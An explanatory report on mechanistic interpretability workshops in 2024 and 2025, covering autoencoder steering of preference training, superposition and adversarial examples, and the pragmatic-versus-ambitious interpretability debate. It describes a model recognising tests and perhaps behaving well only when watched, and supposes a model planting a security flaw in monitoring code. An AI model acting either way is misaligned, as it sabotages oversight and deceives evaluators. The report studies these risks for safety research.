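They tested the method on Google's Gemma-2 chat models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders that Google had released for them. They compared the results with versions of both models that had all their weights fine-tuned with SimPO. They trained the smaller version themselves and took the larger one from SimPO's developers. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Higher scores are better on all three, while a lower loss is better.

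| Model | Version | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Unmodified | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 6.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fully fine-tuned | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | 2.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Steered | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 2.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unmodified | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 6.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fully fine-tuned | 58.24 | 59.4 | 77.78 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Steered | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 2.46 |

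The adapter's loss was close to that of full fine-tuning on the 2B model and lower on the 9B model. However, the steered 9B model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder mixes the features needed for preferences with those needed for mathematics. They note that the steered 2B model kept more mathematical ability than the fine-tuned one, but both had lost nearly all of it.

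The MMLU scores also warrant some caution. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent, and the unmodified 9B model scored only 34. Preference training teaches few new facts, yet it raised that score to 58, so the scores probably depend partly on how the models formatted their answers.

The organisers had asked for fair comparisons of this kind in 2024, but Ferrao and colleagues did not expect their method to perform best. They present it as a diagnostic tool and ran the benchmarks mainly to check that the adapter had picked up the same training signal.

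### Style and honesty

To find out what the adapter had learned, they used a program to sort the autoencoder's features by the text descriptions that come with them. They were interested in "alignment features", which concern ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style features", which concern presentation, such as lists, punctuation and formatting marks. The program's agreement with their own labels ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so it put a fair number of features in the wrong group.

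Adding the adapter to the 2B model reduced alignment features from 23 to about 13 per cent of active features and increased style features from 19 to about 50 per cent. In the 9B model, alignment features fell from 19 to about 9 per cent and style features rose from 12 to about 42 per cent.

A feature can be active without mattering, so they then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the loss again.

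| What the adapter could steer | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All features | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |

On the 2B model, steering style features accounted for 2.54 of the 4.41 points by which the adapter had reduced the loss, while steering alignment features accounted for only 0.05. Per feature, style had nearly 37 times as large an effect as alignment on the 2B model and nearly six times as large an effect on the 9B model. The paper concludes that the model learned to treat good presentation as a sign of quality. Training had also made the models' text less coherent, and switching off the style features partly restored its coherence.

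The ratio makes the 9B results look clearer than they are. Removing both groups raised the loss by 1.64, while removing them one at a time raised it by 0.21 and 0.75, a total of 0.96. Perhaps the two groups partly stand in for each other, the problem Mueller's prize paper warned about in 2024. More than half of the improvement also remained after both groups were removed, so much of it came from features that are about neither style nor alignment.

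The experiment is good evidence that this loss, on this dataset, rewards formatting. It is weaker evidence about ordinary post-training, which the adapter is supposed to represent in a transparent form. The fine-tuned 9B model kept its mathematical ability while the steered one lost all of it, so the two had learned noticeably different things from the same objective. A simpler way to check the main finding is to count the lists and headings in the preferred and rejected answers, or in a model's answers before and after training. The adapter's advantage would be clearest for traits that are harder to count, such as flattery.

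### Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples

Ferrao and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. Two of Stevinson's posters are about superposition itself, and one links it to adversarial examples. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that makes a network give a wrong answer.

The idea goes back to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which trains networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. For example, five features can share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature's direction then has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the two opposite corners. The dot products with the other four features are interference, because they let those features affect this one's score.

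If an attacker can change the input by a total length of 1, the strongest attack spreads the change over all five features in proportion to these numbers. The target's score then moves by √(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 1.58, compared with 1 without superposition. The square of this movement is 2.5, the number of features per dimension, and the two are equal whenever the features have equal length and are evenly spread.

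The Anthropic researchers tested this by working out the best attack on each feature and using whichever did the most damage. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. The researchers acknowledged compelling theories of adversarial examples that did not involve superposition. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2019 that networks pick up faint patterns in the data that predict the right answer but that people can't see.

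*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which came out four months before the San Diego workshop, explains why networks work well on normal inputs despite the interference. A network can learn a threshold for each feature and ignore any score below it. If a hundred other features each shift the target's score by 0.01 in random directions, the total shift will typically be around 0.1, and a threshold of 0.3 will remove it. But an attacker can choose the input so that all hundred shift the score the same way, which gives a total of 1. The mathematical results that allow many features to share few dimensions hold with high probability for random interference, but they do not cover interference chosen by an attacker.

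Stevinson's poster, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), also uses this mechanism to explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another, and why some classes of input are easier to attack than others. The experiments used toy models and public datasets, with well-known attacks that follow the network's gradient to find the most harmful small change to the input.

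For interference to explain why attacks transfer between networks, the networks must arrange their features in similar ways. *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested that they might, because the arrangement depends heavily on which features tend to occur together. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar weak points. Toy models can show that this mechanism is possible, but not how much of a large network's vulnerability comes from superposition and how much from patterns of the kind Ilyas described.

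### Features that occur together

Stevinson's second poster was about how such correlations shape the arrangement of features. His description closely matches *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote later. Prieto and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly studied superposition with features that are rare and uncorrelated. In that setting interference is only noise, so the network spreads its features as far apart as it can, which produces regular shapes like the pentagon.

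Real text is different because some words often appear together. To study this, Prieto and colleagues built a test setting called Bag-of-Words Superposition. It represents a piece of internet text as a list with one entry per vocabulary word: 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if not. If the vocabulary were "cat", "dog", "the", "ran" and "sat", then "the cat sat" would be (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). A network has to store these lists in superposition.

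Overlap between two words' directions is useful when the words usually occur together. Suppose the directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.3. When a text contains both words, the interference raises each word's score from 1 to 1.3. When it contains only one, the absent word gets a false score of 0.3, which a threshold can remove.

Prieto and colleagues found that this arrangement is more common in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This makes sense because two overlapping directions can together reach a score of 1 at a length of about 0.88, and shorter directions mean smaller weights.

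The arrangement also produces rings and clusters of related words. Other researchers had already seen both in real language models, and the standard picture did not explain them. A ring might contain the months of the year in order, for example, if neighbouring months are mentioned together more often than distant ones. The 2026 study of word co-occurrence that revised the explanation in Vienna's first-prize paper similarly attributes much of the geometry inside a language model to which words appear together.

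If this is right, the angles between features would also carry information, which a sparse autoencoder's list of active features leaves out. How far this applies to large language models is still uncertain, because a bag of words discards word order and the researchers decide in advance that each word is a feature, whereas a language model has to form its own features.

### Writing text to activate a feature

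Stevinson's third poster is about finding inputs that activate features an autoencoder has already learned. This is harder than generating images that activate a neuron, as the Circuits researchers did, because the text that activates a feature most strongly may be gibberish, which reveals little about what the feature does in normal use.

*ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that try to generate fluent text with a chosen effect inside a model. Some of its tasks test this ability directly, and others approximate uses in AI safety, such as finding ordinary wording that triggers a particular behaviour.

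One of the basic tasks covers 205 features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama models. The researchers chose features that vary in ways they expected to affect difficulty, including density, the share of tokens on which a feature is active. The features also vary in how widely their activation spreads, from one point in a text to a whole paragraph. This variety makes it harder for a method that works only on common, local features to score well.

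A high score on ContextBench shows that a method can activate a feature, not that the feature's label is right. The text the method finds can still help check the label. If a feature is labeled "legal disputes" but the fluent text that activates it most is about cooking, the label should be changed. InversionView, the second-prize method in 2024, also generated inputs to interpret a network, but it looked for all the inputs that produce a given activation, while ContextBench tests methods that look for text that activates one feature as strongly as possible.

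### What changed between Vienna and San Diego

The papers chosen in San Diego can't be counted by topic without a list of them, but the four that their authors have identified can be compared with the five prize papers of 2024.

| Paper | Subject | Models or data | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ContextBench* | Finding text that activates a feature | Gemma-2-2B and Llama | June 2025 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | What preference training changes | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | September 2025 |
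| *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* | Why small changes fool networks | Toy models and public datasets | October 2025 |
| Prieto and colleagues | How correlated features are arranged | Bag-of-words lists from internet text | March 2026 |

The clearest difference from 2024 is in how the papers use sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues trained their own on board-game models and asked whether the autoencoders found the right features. Ferrao and colleagues and the ContextBench team took autoencoders that others had trained on language models and used them as tools. But the 2024 doubts about whether autoencoders find the right features still apply. Ferrao and colleagues used a linear probe, the older method that had outscored autoencoders on chess and Othello, as a low-compute check on which layer to steer.

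Circuits are also less prominent than in 2024. Two of that year's papers were mainly about whether researchers had found the right circuits, but none of these four is. The interest in what post-training does to a model fits the more pragmatic side of the field's dispute over its aims.

Four papers out of more than 300 submissions are too few to establish a trend, and Stevinson presented three of them. The sample is also biased towards people who keep a website. The organisers told authors they took "an expansive view" of what advances the field, so the full programme was surely more varied.

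The largest model in these papers has 9 billion parameters, only slightly more than the 8 billion of the largest in the 2024 prize papers, although companies' own models had improved greatly in between. Academic researchers depend on downloadable model weights and on autoencoders that someone else has paid to train, and both are easier to get for small models.

Most of the prize papers from the Vienna workshop reached a main conference, but it is unclear whether any of these four had done so by late 2026. The full papers are all public. Prieto and colleagues have also released their code, so other groups can test the claim about correlations.

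## Talks, panels and attendance on the day

In Vienna, the organisers gave most of the day to presenters of accepted papers. They held the workshop in one room of the Messe Wien exhibition centre and published this timetable on the workshop's site.

| Time | Session |
|---|---|
| 09:00–09:30 | Welcome and talk by David Bau |
| 09:30–10:30 | Oral presentations |
| 10:30–11:00 | Spotlight talks |
| 11:00–12:00 | Posters |
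| 12:00–13:00 | Panel discussion |
| 13:00–14:00 | Lunch |
| 14:00–14:30 | Spotlight talks |
| 14:30–15:30 | Posters |
| 15:30–16:00 | Coffee |
| 16:00–16:30 | Talk by Asma Ghandeharioun |
| 16:30–17:00 | Talk by Chris Olah (remote) |
| 18:30 onwards | Evening social, by invitation |

Contributed papers took up four hours, or about 60 per cent of the programme excluding lunch and coffee. The invited talks and welcome took an hour and a half, and the panel took an hour. Posters had two of the four hours, which is not long for 93 papers. If the organisers divided the posters evenly, each session had about 46, and a visitor who spent five minutes at each poster could see 12 in an hour-long session.

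### Speakers and panellists in Vienna

Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, had co-written the 2022 paper on editing facts stored in a language model. Ghandeharioun, a researcher at Google, was the lead author of Patchscopes, which the organisers listed among the versions of activation patching worth discussing. Patchscopes copies an activation from one prompt into another designed to make the model describe what the activation represents. If the model describes a particular person, the activation probably identified that person.

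Olah, by then at Anthropic, closed the day remotely. The published timetables don't include titles for the three talks, and there seems to be no detailed written account of what the speakers argued. In the conference programme, Barez and colleagues link to recordings of everything except the poster sessions.

The panelists were Naomi Saphra of Harvard, Atticus Geiger of the Pr(Ai)²R Group, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. EleutherAI is the non-profit that released the Pythia models. Conmy had worked with Kevin Wang on the circuit a language model uses to choose between two names, then led work on finding circuits automatically. Later that year, Saphra and Wiegreffe published their account of the field's two communities.

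In the announcement, Nanda had also named Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, as a speaker, but Steinhardt does not appear in the timetable. The hands-on TransformerLens tutorial that the organisers had planned is also missing, and it would have been the only session aimed mainly at newcomers. The organisers do not seem to have explained either change.

### The day in San Diego

No hour-by-hour timetable for the 2025 workshop seems to be public. NeurIPS lists it from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., which was probably a standard slot because the other workshops that day have the same hours. NeurIPS also lists three invited talks separately, and its entry *Posters (Session 2)* (2025) implies at least two poster sessions. It is unclear whether there was a panel or how the organisers divided the time between invited speakers and authors.

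Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended, about 2 per cent of the 29,000 at the conference. They do not say how they counted, and as organisers proposing another edition they have a reason to quote a high number. People also come and go all day at a workshop, so there may have been far fewer in the room at any one time. The organisers do not seem to have published a count for Vienna, so it is impossible to say how much attendance grew.

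The workshop also competed for people interested in the insides of neural networks with three others held at the same time: CogInterp, which applied cognitive science to deep learning models; NeurReps; and a workshop on what transformers can and cannot compute.

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Sign up for the mech interp workshop directory!* (2025), posted three weeks before the workshop, Nanda explained why there was a public directory of attendees. He had always found it frustrating to work out who was at NeurIPS. Anyone could read the entries in a spreadsheet.

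### What the 2025 speakers talked about

Olah again gave a remote talk, *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025). Stevinson described it in *NeurIPS 2025* as an account of Anthropic's interpretability journey and picked it as a favourite.

Stevinson's other favourite talk was *Towards a Pareto Frontier of Interpretability* (2025) by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, which covered 15 years of research in 15 minutes. A Pareto frontier is the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. For example, one method might explain a model in more detail while another is quicker to use, and neither would be better overall. Kim's experience goes back well before the term "mechanistic interpretability". She had worked on tests showing that some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones.

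Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the non-profit research lab Transluce, gave the talk *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). Training a machine learning system end to end means training all of it directly for the final goal, instead of building it from separately designed stages. In interpretability, that would mean training a system to give good explanations. Researchers now usually use separate methods to find features, label them and then assemble them into circuits.

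*My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, a blog post by a researcher who presented a poster, gives the best impression of the day as a whole. It describes main talks that either dealt with the field's difficulties, following a recent announcement by Google DeepMind, or offered a counterpoint or a way forward. The researcher found this very interesting, "but not the most uplifting vision", and could not say which view prevailed. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with other evidence that the argument over the announcement dominated the meeting.

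### Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic research

About a week before the workshop, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year, the team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks as fully as possible. It now worked on problems that it thought had to be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Of these, it chose the ones that interpretability researchers were especially well placed to solve, and it measured progress on concrete tasks. The team acknowledged that much of this work was not mechanistic interpretability, and urged researchers in industry and academia who shared its goals to take the same approach.

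In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk at a FAR.AI event that same week, Nanda (2025) gave two examples that had influenced him, one of which was Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour. But it was also far better than earlier models at recognising tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also score 0 per cent.

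Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs.

1. They recorded the model's activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and on one like "you are talking to a real user".
2. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first, which gave a vector for the difference between being tested and being used.
3. They subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the evaluation, so that the model would be less likely to treat it as a test.

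In a made-up example with two numbers, the test prompt gives (3, 1) and the real-user prompt gives (1, 1), so the difference is (2, 0). If the activation during an evaluation is (2.5, 4), subtracting the difference leaves (0.5, 4). The first number is now closer to its value for a real user, and the second, which might represent the subject of the conversation, is unchanged.

Nanda said that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result, and that a single subtraction had worked. He added that nobody could have done the experiment a year earlier, because models were not yet good enough at recognising tests. More capable models let researchers directly study some problems they previously had to guess about.

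The example shows that a simple method can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that earlier research was useless. Steering relies on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and researchers trying to understand networks had studied that idea for years. If a steered model misbehaves more often, it is also hard to know whether it has stopped recognising the test or the subtraction has disturbed its behaviour in some other way.

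### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

Nanda's other example was his own team's work on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve the autoencoders' scores on the usual measures, such as how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations, but Nanda did not think he learned much from those scores. The team then started asking what people could do with the autoencoders, and tested them on tasks with clear right answers.

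The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations when researchers didn't know what was happening in a model. Simpler tools, such as linear probes and steering vectors, did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Two papers from the workshops fit this division. Karvonen and colleagues got better results from probes than from their autoencoders on chess and Othello, where they had listed in advance the facts to look for. Ferrao and colleagues used an autoencoder to find out what preference training had changed, and the results pointed to formatting.

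### How the team chooses and checks its research

Nanda calls a project's final aim its North Star. An example is making future models believe they are not being tested. Because those models don't exist yet, the team picks a proxy task that it can measure on today's models and that it expects to track the final aim. The task has to show both that an insight is true, since researchers can easily fool themselves, and that it is useful, since many true facts about a network make no difference to safety.

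This leaves room for curiosity-driven research. Members of the team had been reading transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 model and following up on whatever looked strange. The team limits such exploration to a fixed period, ideally two weeks. The researchers then look for an objective task to test whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try another approach or move to another problem.

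According to Nanda, the team also has skills that matter outside mechanistic interpretability. Its members know how to change a model's internals, and they have experience with the many ways experiments on a model's behaviour can mislead. Nanda imagined a company catching its model putting a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. To respond properly, the company would need a rigorous account of what happened, including whether the model acted deliberately or was just confused. The researchers might get that account from careful experiments on the model's behaviour, without tracing any circuits.

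Nanda's team had earlier given a narrower justification for its work. Many researchers hoped to reverse engineer a model so completely that they could say for certain it contained no deception. In a statement quoted in NBC News' *At AI's biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery*, Nanda wrote that "grand goals like near-complete reverse-engineering still feel far out of reach". His team wanted its work to produce useful results within about ten years.

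### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led interpretability research at OpenAI, published a reply on 5 December, two days before the workshop. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defended the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work and disputed claims that it was dead. NBC News presented the two posts as a split between the companies' teams, but Gao described the post as a personal opinion that did not necessarily represent the rest of OpenAI's team.

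One of Gao's reasons is that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out why it behaves as it does. A programmer can look for a fault by changing one thing at a time and watching the output, or by following the program step by step to see where it goes wrong. Someone who understood a network's mechanisms could do the second. For the model that put a flaw into monitoring code, this could settle whether it had acted deliberately, even if it would behave the same way in every available test whether or not the flaw was deliberate.

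Gao also argued that the ambitious approach was making progress, with circuits becoming simpler and tests of them more rigorous. He cited his team's recent work on circuit sparsity. The team trained transformers with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For each simple task, it then removed as much of the network as it could while maintaining performance, and studied the small circuit that remained.

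Shi and colleagues reported in Vienna that two published circuits in GPT-2 small contained many unnecessary edges. Training a network with most of its weights held at zero addresses this problem, because the network has fewer connections that could be included unnecessarily. However, researchers have to train a special network, which is less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. Understanding it does not by itself explain the models that companies sell.

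According to *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, another ambitious approach, singular learning theory, came up twice in the San Diego talks as a contrast to Google DeepMind's agenda. The theory is a branch of mathematics that studies the many settings of a network's weights that fit its training data almost equally well. Its supporters hope the shape of this set will reveal how a network is organised and how its abilities form during training. The post's author had just joined Timaeus, an organisation that works on the theory, and so may have been listening for it. Several people at the conference told the author they had tried to read about the theory and found it too hard.

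### What the disagreement turns on

Both sides agree that researchers need a way to check their progress, but they trust different checks. Researchers who aim for full understanding can measure how small a circuit is and how closely it matches the whole model's behaviour. Nanda's experience with autoencoders is a reason not to rely on such measurements, because his team also had numbers to improve. The comparison is not quite fair, since testing whether a circuit works in isolation is stricter than measuring how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations. His other requirement, usefulness, is harder to meet, because an explanation of a small circuit can be entirely correct and still useless.

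Success on proxy tasks with today's models may not carry over to later ones. A future model might recognise tests in two separate ways, and subtracting the vector for one would leave the other working. The model might then still recognise the test and behave well for that reason, and researchers would wrongly conclude that it was safe. Mueller described the same problem of several sufficient causes in his prize paper. Someone who understood the whole mechanism would know to look for the second way. Google DeepMind's team could reply that it would test for this too, but it would first have to suspect that the second way existed.

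A complete understanding of today's networks would help little if it came after AI systems had already become dangerous. Nanda's ten-year limit makes this a strong objection, though nobody has shown how long full understanding would take. A reader who replied to Gao made a related complaint about appeals to how good something would be when it is probably impossible. Another reader asked Gao what ambitious interpretability would let people do apart from debugging.

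The argument also depends on what researchers want. Google DeepMind appealed to people who shared its goals, and only "on the margin", meaning that more people should work this way than currently did. A scientist who wants to know how networks compute their answers has no reason to accept a test of usefulness. The same goes for much of the work the workshop's organisers invited in 2024 under the heading of basic science.

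The two approaches can support each other. One reader of Gao's post thought it very good that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different things, as long as both kept publishing. Pragmatic researchers can use methods that ambitious research produces, and their tests on real tasks can show which of those methods work. Deciding how to divide people and money between the two is harder, and neither post gives a way to calculate it.

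### A debate becomes the 2026 programme

NeurIPS barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshop, so Nanda, the best-known advocate of the pragmatic approach, could not give a talk on it in San Diego. The invited speakers discussed it instead.

The organisers of the 2026 edition in Seoul made the disagreement part of their plans. In their abstract, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno promise debate between the two approaches and presentations of new methods, but they do not name any speakers or explain what form the debate would take.

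The choice made sense for a third edition because the dispute was only a few months old, so the team had something new to offer. It also let researchers who had followed the argument through blog posts question each other in person.

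## Did the workshops join two research communities or keep them apart?

Pragmatic and ambitious researchers disagree about aims, but they belong to one field and read the same blogs. It is harder to say whether the workshops also brought that field closer to other researchers, partly because the people who have answered the question were thinking of divides between different groups.

### Companies, universities and NLP researchers

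The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop organisers wanted to close the gap between companies and universities. They wrote on the 2024 site that much of the work still happened "in relatively disparate circles", and they hoped a meeting would start a conversation between them. Nanda called the workshop a lagging indicator of academic legitimacy, which implies that universities and conferences had already started to accept the field and that the workshop was more a sign of that acceptance than its cause. He also saw a chance for field building, which in AI safety mostly means attracting and training new people. A workshop can do that without any contact with researchers who had studied language models for years under another name.

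Saphra and Wiegreffe write that ACL and BlackboxNLP "have struggled to engage" the mechanistic interpretability community, which prefers machine learning venues and new workshops such as the ICML 2024 workshop in Vienna. They accept that mechanistic researchers had begun to take general machine learning conferences more seriously, but say these researchers had not made the same effort with NLP tracks and workshops that have similar aims and methods. By their account, Nanda conceded this point in a panel discussion at BlackboxNLP in 2023.

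The NLP side had invited the newcomers. In a Twitter post that year, Belinkov told them that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that every main NLP conference had an interpretability track. Belinkov asked them to submit work there even if they disagreed with other approaches, because meeting at common conferences would help the community grow. The BlackboxNLP organisers set up the 2023 panel for the same reason, and the panellists discussed the divide.

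Mechanistic researchers had some practical reasons to publish outside NLP venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that ACL's preprint policy put people off. It restricted authors from posting drafts publicly around the time of review, which would have been hard for anyone used to publishing results on a blog as soon as they were ready. ACL had dropped the policy by the time they wrote. Machine learning conferences also had the readers these researchers wanted. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Most people at ICML would probably have missed a result that appeared only at an NLP workshop.

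The organisers and their critics could therefore both be right. The Vienna workshop may have brought company and university researchers together while the NLP interpretability community remained as separate as before.

Later writers have mostly been more optimistic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote in 2025 that the clash "ultimately spurred a productive dialogue" and led both communities to combine their methods, but they don't name a meeting or joint method that came out of it. They rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are more guarded and say that using the same term "has not fully unified these communities". In their 2026 survey, Barez, Saphra and others do report growing convergence under one name.

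Saphra and Wiegreffe also attribute the convergence to students' need for advisers and researchers' need for grants. By 2024, much of the enthusiasm and money was going to work that people called mechanistic. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, had given millions in grants for it. If NLP researchers adopted the name for these reasons, its spread reflects where the funding was and is weak evidence that the two groups read each other's papers.

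They also warned that people worried about AI risk might one day lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and take some of the resources with them. A mild version of this happened at Google DeepMind in late 2025, when Nanda's team gave up on near-complete reverse engineering but kept studying models' internals. By 2026 the organisers chose to feature the dispute over this change, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno don't mention the older divide with NLP in their abstract for Seoul.

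### The people on the committees and panels

Both critics had roles in the workshops, which is evidence against the idea that mechanistic researchers kept to themselves. Saphra sat on the panel in Vienna a few months before the critique came out, and NeurIPS lists Wiegreffe among the organisers in San Diego.

Neither appointment is evidence that anything changed. There seems to be no detailed written account of what Saphra told the panel, and Wiegreffe's role in San Diego is uncertain because the two published lists of organisers differ.

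Other organisers also began their interpretability work outside the blog-first community, before anyone called such work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching to two 2020 papers, and Atticus Geiger, who helped organise both workshops, was lead author of one. Julius Adebayo, a 2025 organiser, was lead author of the 2018 paper that tested saliency maps. Been Kim, a co-author of that paper, gave a keynote at the 2025 workshop in San Diego.

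The reading list in the 2024 call for papers is a more direct test of whether the organisers knew the older work. They cite several dozen studies as starting points for discussion. They credit activation patching to the other 2020 paper, by Jesse Vig and colleagues, whereas Nanda had credited a later paper in his 2022 glossary. However, Vig's paper is the only study of language models from before 2021 on the list. The organisers also recommend linear probes as a baseline but cite none of the NLP research on how to use them properly. Saphra and Wiegreffe had noticed the same neglect of older work in popular tutorials, many of which start their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

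Organisers of the two workshops also spoke at workshops run by others. NeurIPS 2024 had no workshop dedicated to mechanistic interpretability, but Geiger gave a talk at one of its workshops on the current state of interpretability, according to the NeurIPS programme. At another, on the past, present and future of interpretable AI, Nanda assessed the evidence for sparse autoencoders and their biggest problems (*Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The Interplay workshop's *Schedule* lists Wiegreffe as the first invited speaker at its October 2025 meeting. These invitations suggest that people outside the committees took the organisers seriously, but they came mostly from machine learning researchers, so they have little bearing on Belinkov's complaint.

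### Nine papers from Vienna

The papers may represent the community better than the committees do, because anyone could submit one. The five prize papers and four others that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite are a small sample of the 93 papers accepted in 2024.

The other four are all about sparse autoencoders. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used them to find more curve detectors in the image network where Olah's team had found the original family, at orientations missing from that family. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, Makelov (2024) tested whether features that an autoencoder finds on its own can change a model's behaviour as well as features that a researcher defines in advance. On the task of choosing between two named people, the features from one type of autoencoder almost matched the predefined ones.

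Kissane et al. (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the same task and also asked why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same job. Their autoencoders suggested that some heads respond to long repeated passages and others to short ones, and further analysis supported this. In the remaining paper, Dan Braun and three co-authors trained autoencoders end to end to preserve a model's final predictions after reconstruction.

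| Paper | Was the lead author at a university in 2024? | Later at a main conference? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes, Chicago | ICLR 2025 |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, Saarland | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes, Columbia | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Mueller | Yes, Northeastern | – |
| Karvonen and colleagues | No | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Braun and colleagues | No | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Kissane et al. | No | – |
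| Gorton | No | – |
| Makelov | No | – |

Four of the nine lead authors were at universities, and all four won prizes or honourable mentions. Braun worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the other four were mostly independent researchers. No company employee led a paper, but staff at Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-authored one each. People with no academic post therefore presented alongside statisticians and computational linguists, as the organisers had hoped, but companies played a smaller part than the organisers' announcement implied.

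The subjects of the papers support the critics more. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often sets the agenda for mechanistic interpretability, and they list these four papers among the many that followed its 2023 results on sparse autoencoders. They add that NLP researchers had been interested in sparse representations for years. But they chose the four papers as examples of a trend, so the sample cannot show what share of the 93 papers was about autoencoders.

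### Where the papers went next

Five of the nine papers later appeared in the main track of a leading conference, and the other four apparently did not. This suggests that the workshop's reviewers accepted some work that also met main-track standards. Employers seem to have valued the acceptances too. In a short news item, *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024), Saarland University congratulated Huang and three co-authors on their second prize. This is a small example of the legitimacy that Nanda described.

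The workshop deserves little credit for the later publications. NeurIPS closed its 2024 submissions on 22 May, a week before the workshop's own deadline, so the four NeurIPS papers went to the main track before they went to the workshop. Discussions in Vienna may have improved them, but the researchers did not need the workshop to introduce them to formal publication. Only Park and colleagues submitted to their conference after the workshop, and they were already academics.

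There is very little evidence on how many papers started as forum posts. Nobody appears to have compared all 93 titles with the forums' archives, and a count would have to exclude the many LessWrong posts that summarise a finished paper. Kissane et al. are one clear case, as some of the team posted early results on LessWrong in January 2024, before the paper went through anonymous review and became a poster. The organisers had hoped to open this kind of path for researchers who publish on blogs first. The paper seems to have gone no further than the workshop.

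Nine papers are also too few for firm conclusions. Even in a random sample, five out of nine papers reaching a main conference would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 85 per cent. This sample was far from random, since prize papers make up more than half of it but only about 5 per cent of the programme. Four of the five prize papers reached a main conference, compared with one of the four others, so the rate for all 93 papers was probably lower than the sample suggests. There is even less evidence for San Diego, with only four papers identified.

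### Whether the standards were looser

The NLP researchers who criticised mechanistic papers in 2023 and 2024 said that the results were not new and that the papers missed earlier studies and better baselines. They seldom complained about how venues reviewed the papers. A workshop with careful reviewers could still accept such papers if none of the reviewers had read the older literature, and originality was the first criterion the Vienna organisers gave them.

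Park and colleagues, for example, won first prize for a paper reporting that a model's vectors for related categories were orthogonal, but they had not checked thoroughly whether random vectors would give the same result. NLP researchers had learned from probing in 2018 and 2019 that this check matters, because random representations can seem to contain as much information as trained ones. Reviewers who knew that history might have asked for a more thorough check before the organisers awarded the prize.

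The same case suggests that bloggers were not always less careful than academics. Park's team worked at a university and wrote in the style of academic statistics, while the people who spotted the problem posted their objection on LessWrong. Makelov and Karvonen, neither of whom was at a university, both compared autoencoders with methods in which the researcher specifies the features in advance. Based on this small amount of evidence, an author's workplace was a poor guide to how careful the experiments were.

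### How BlackboxNLP reviews papers

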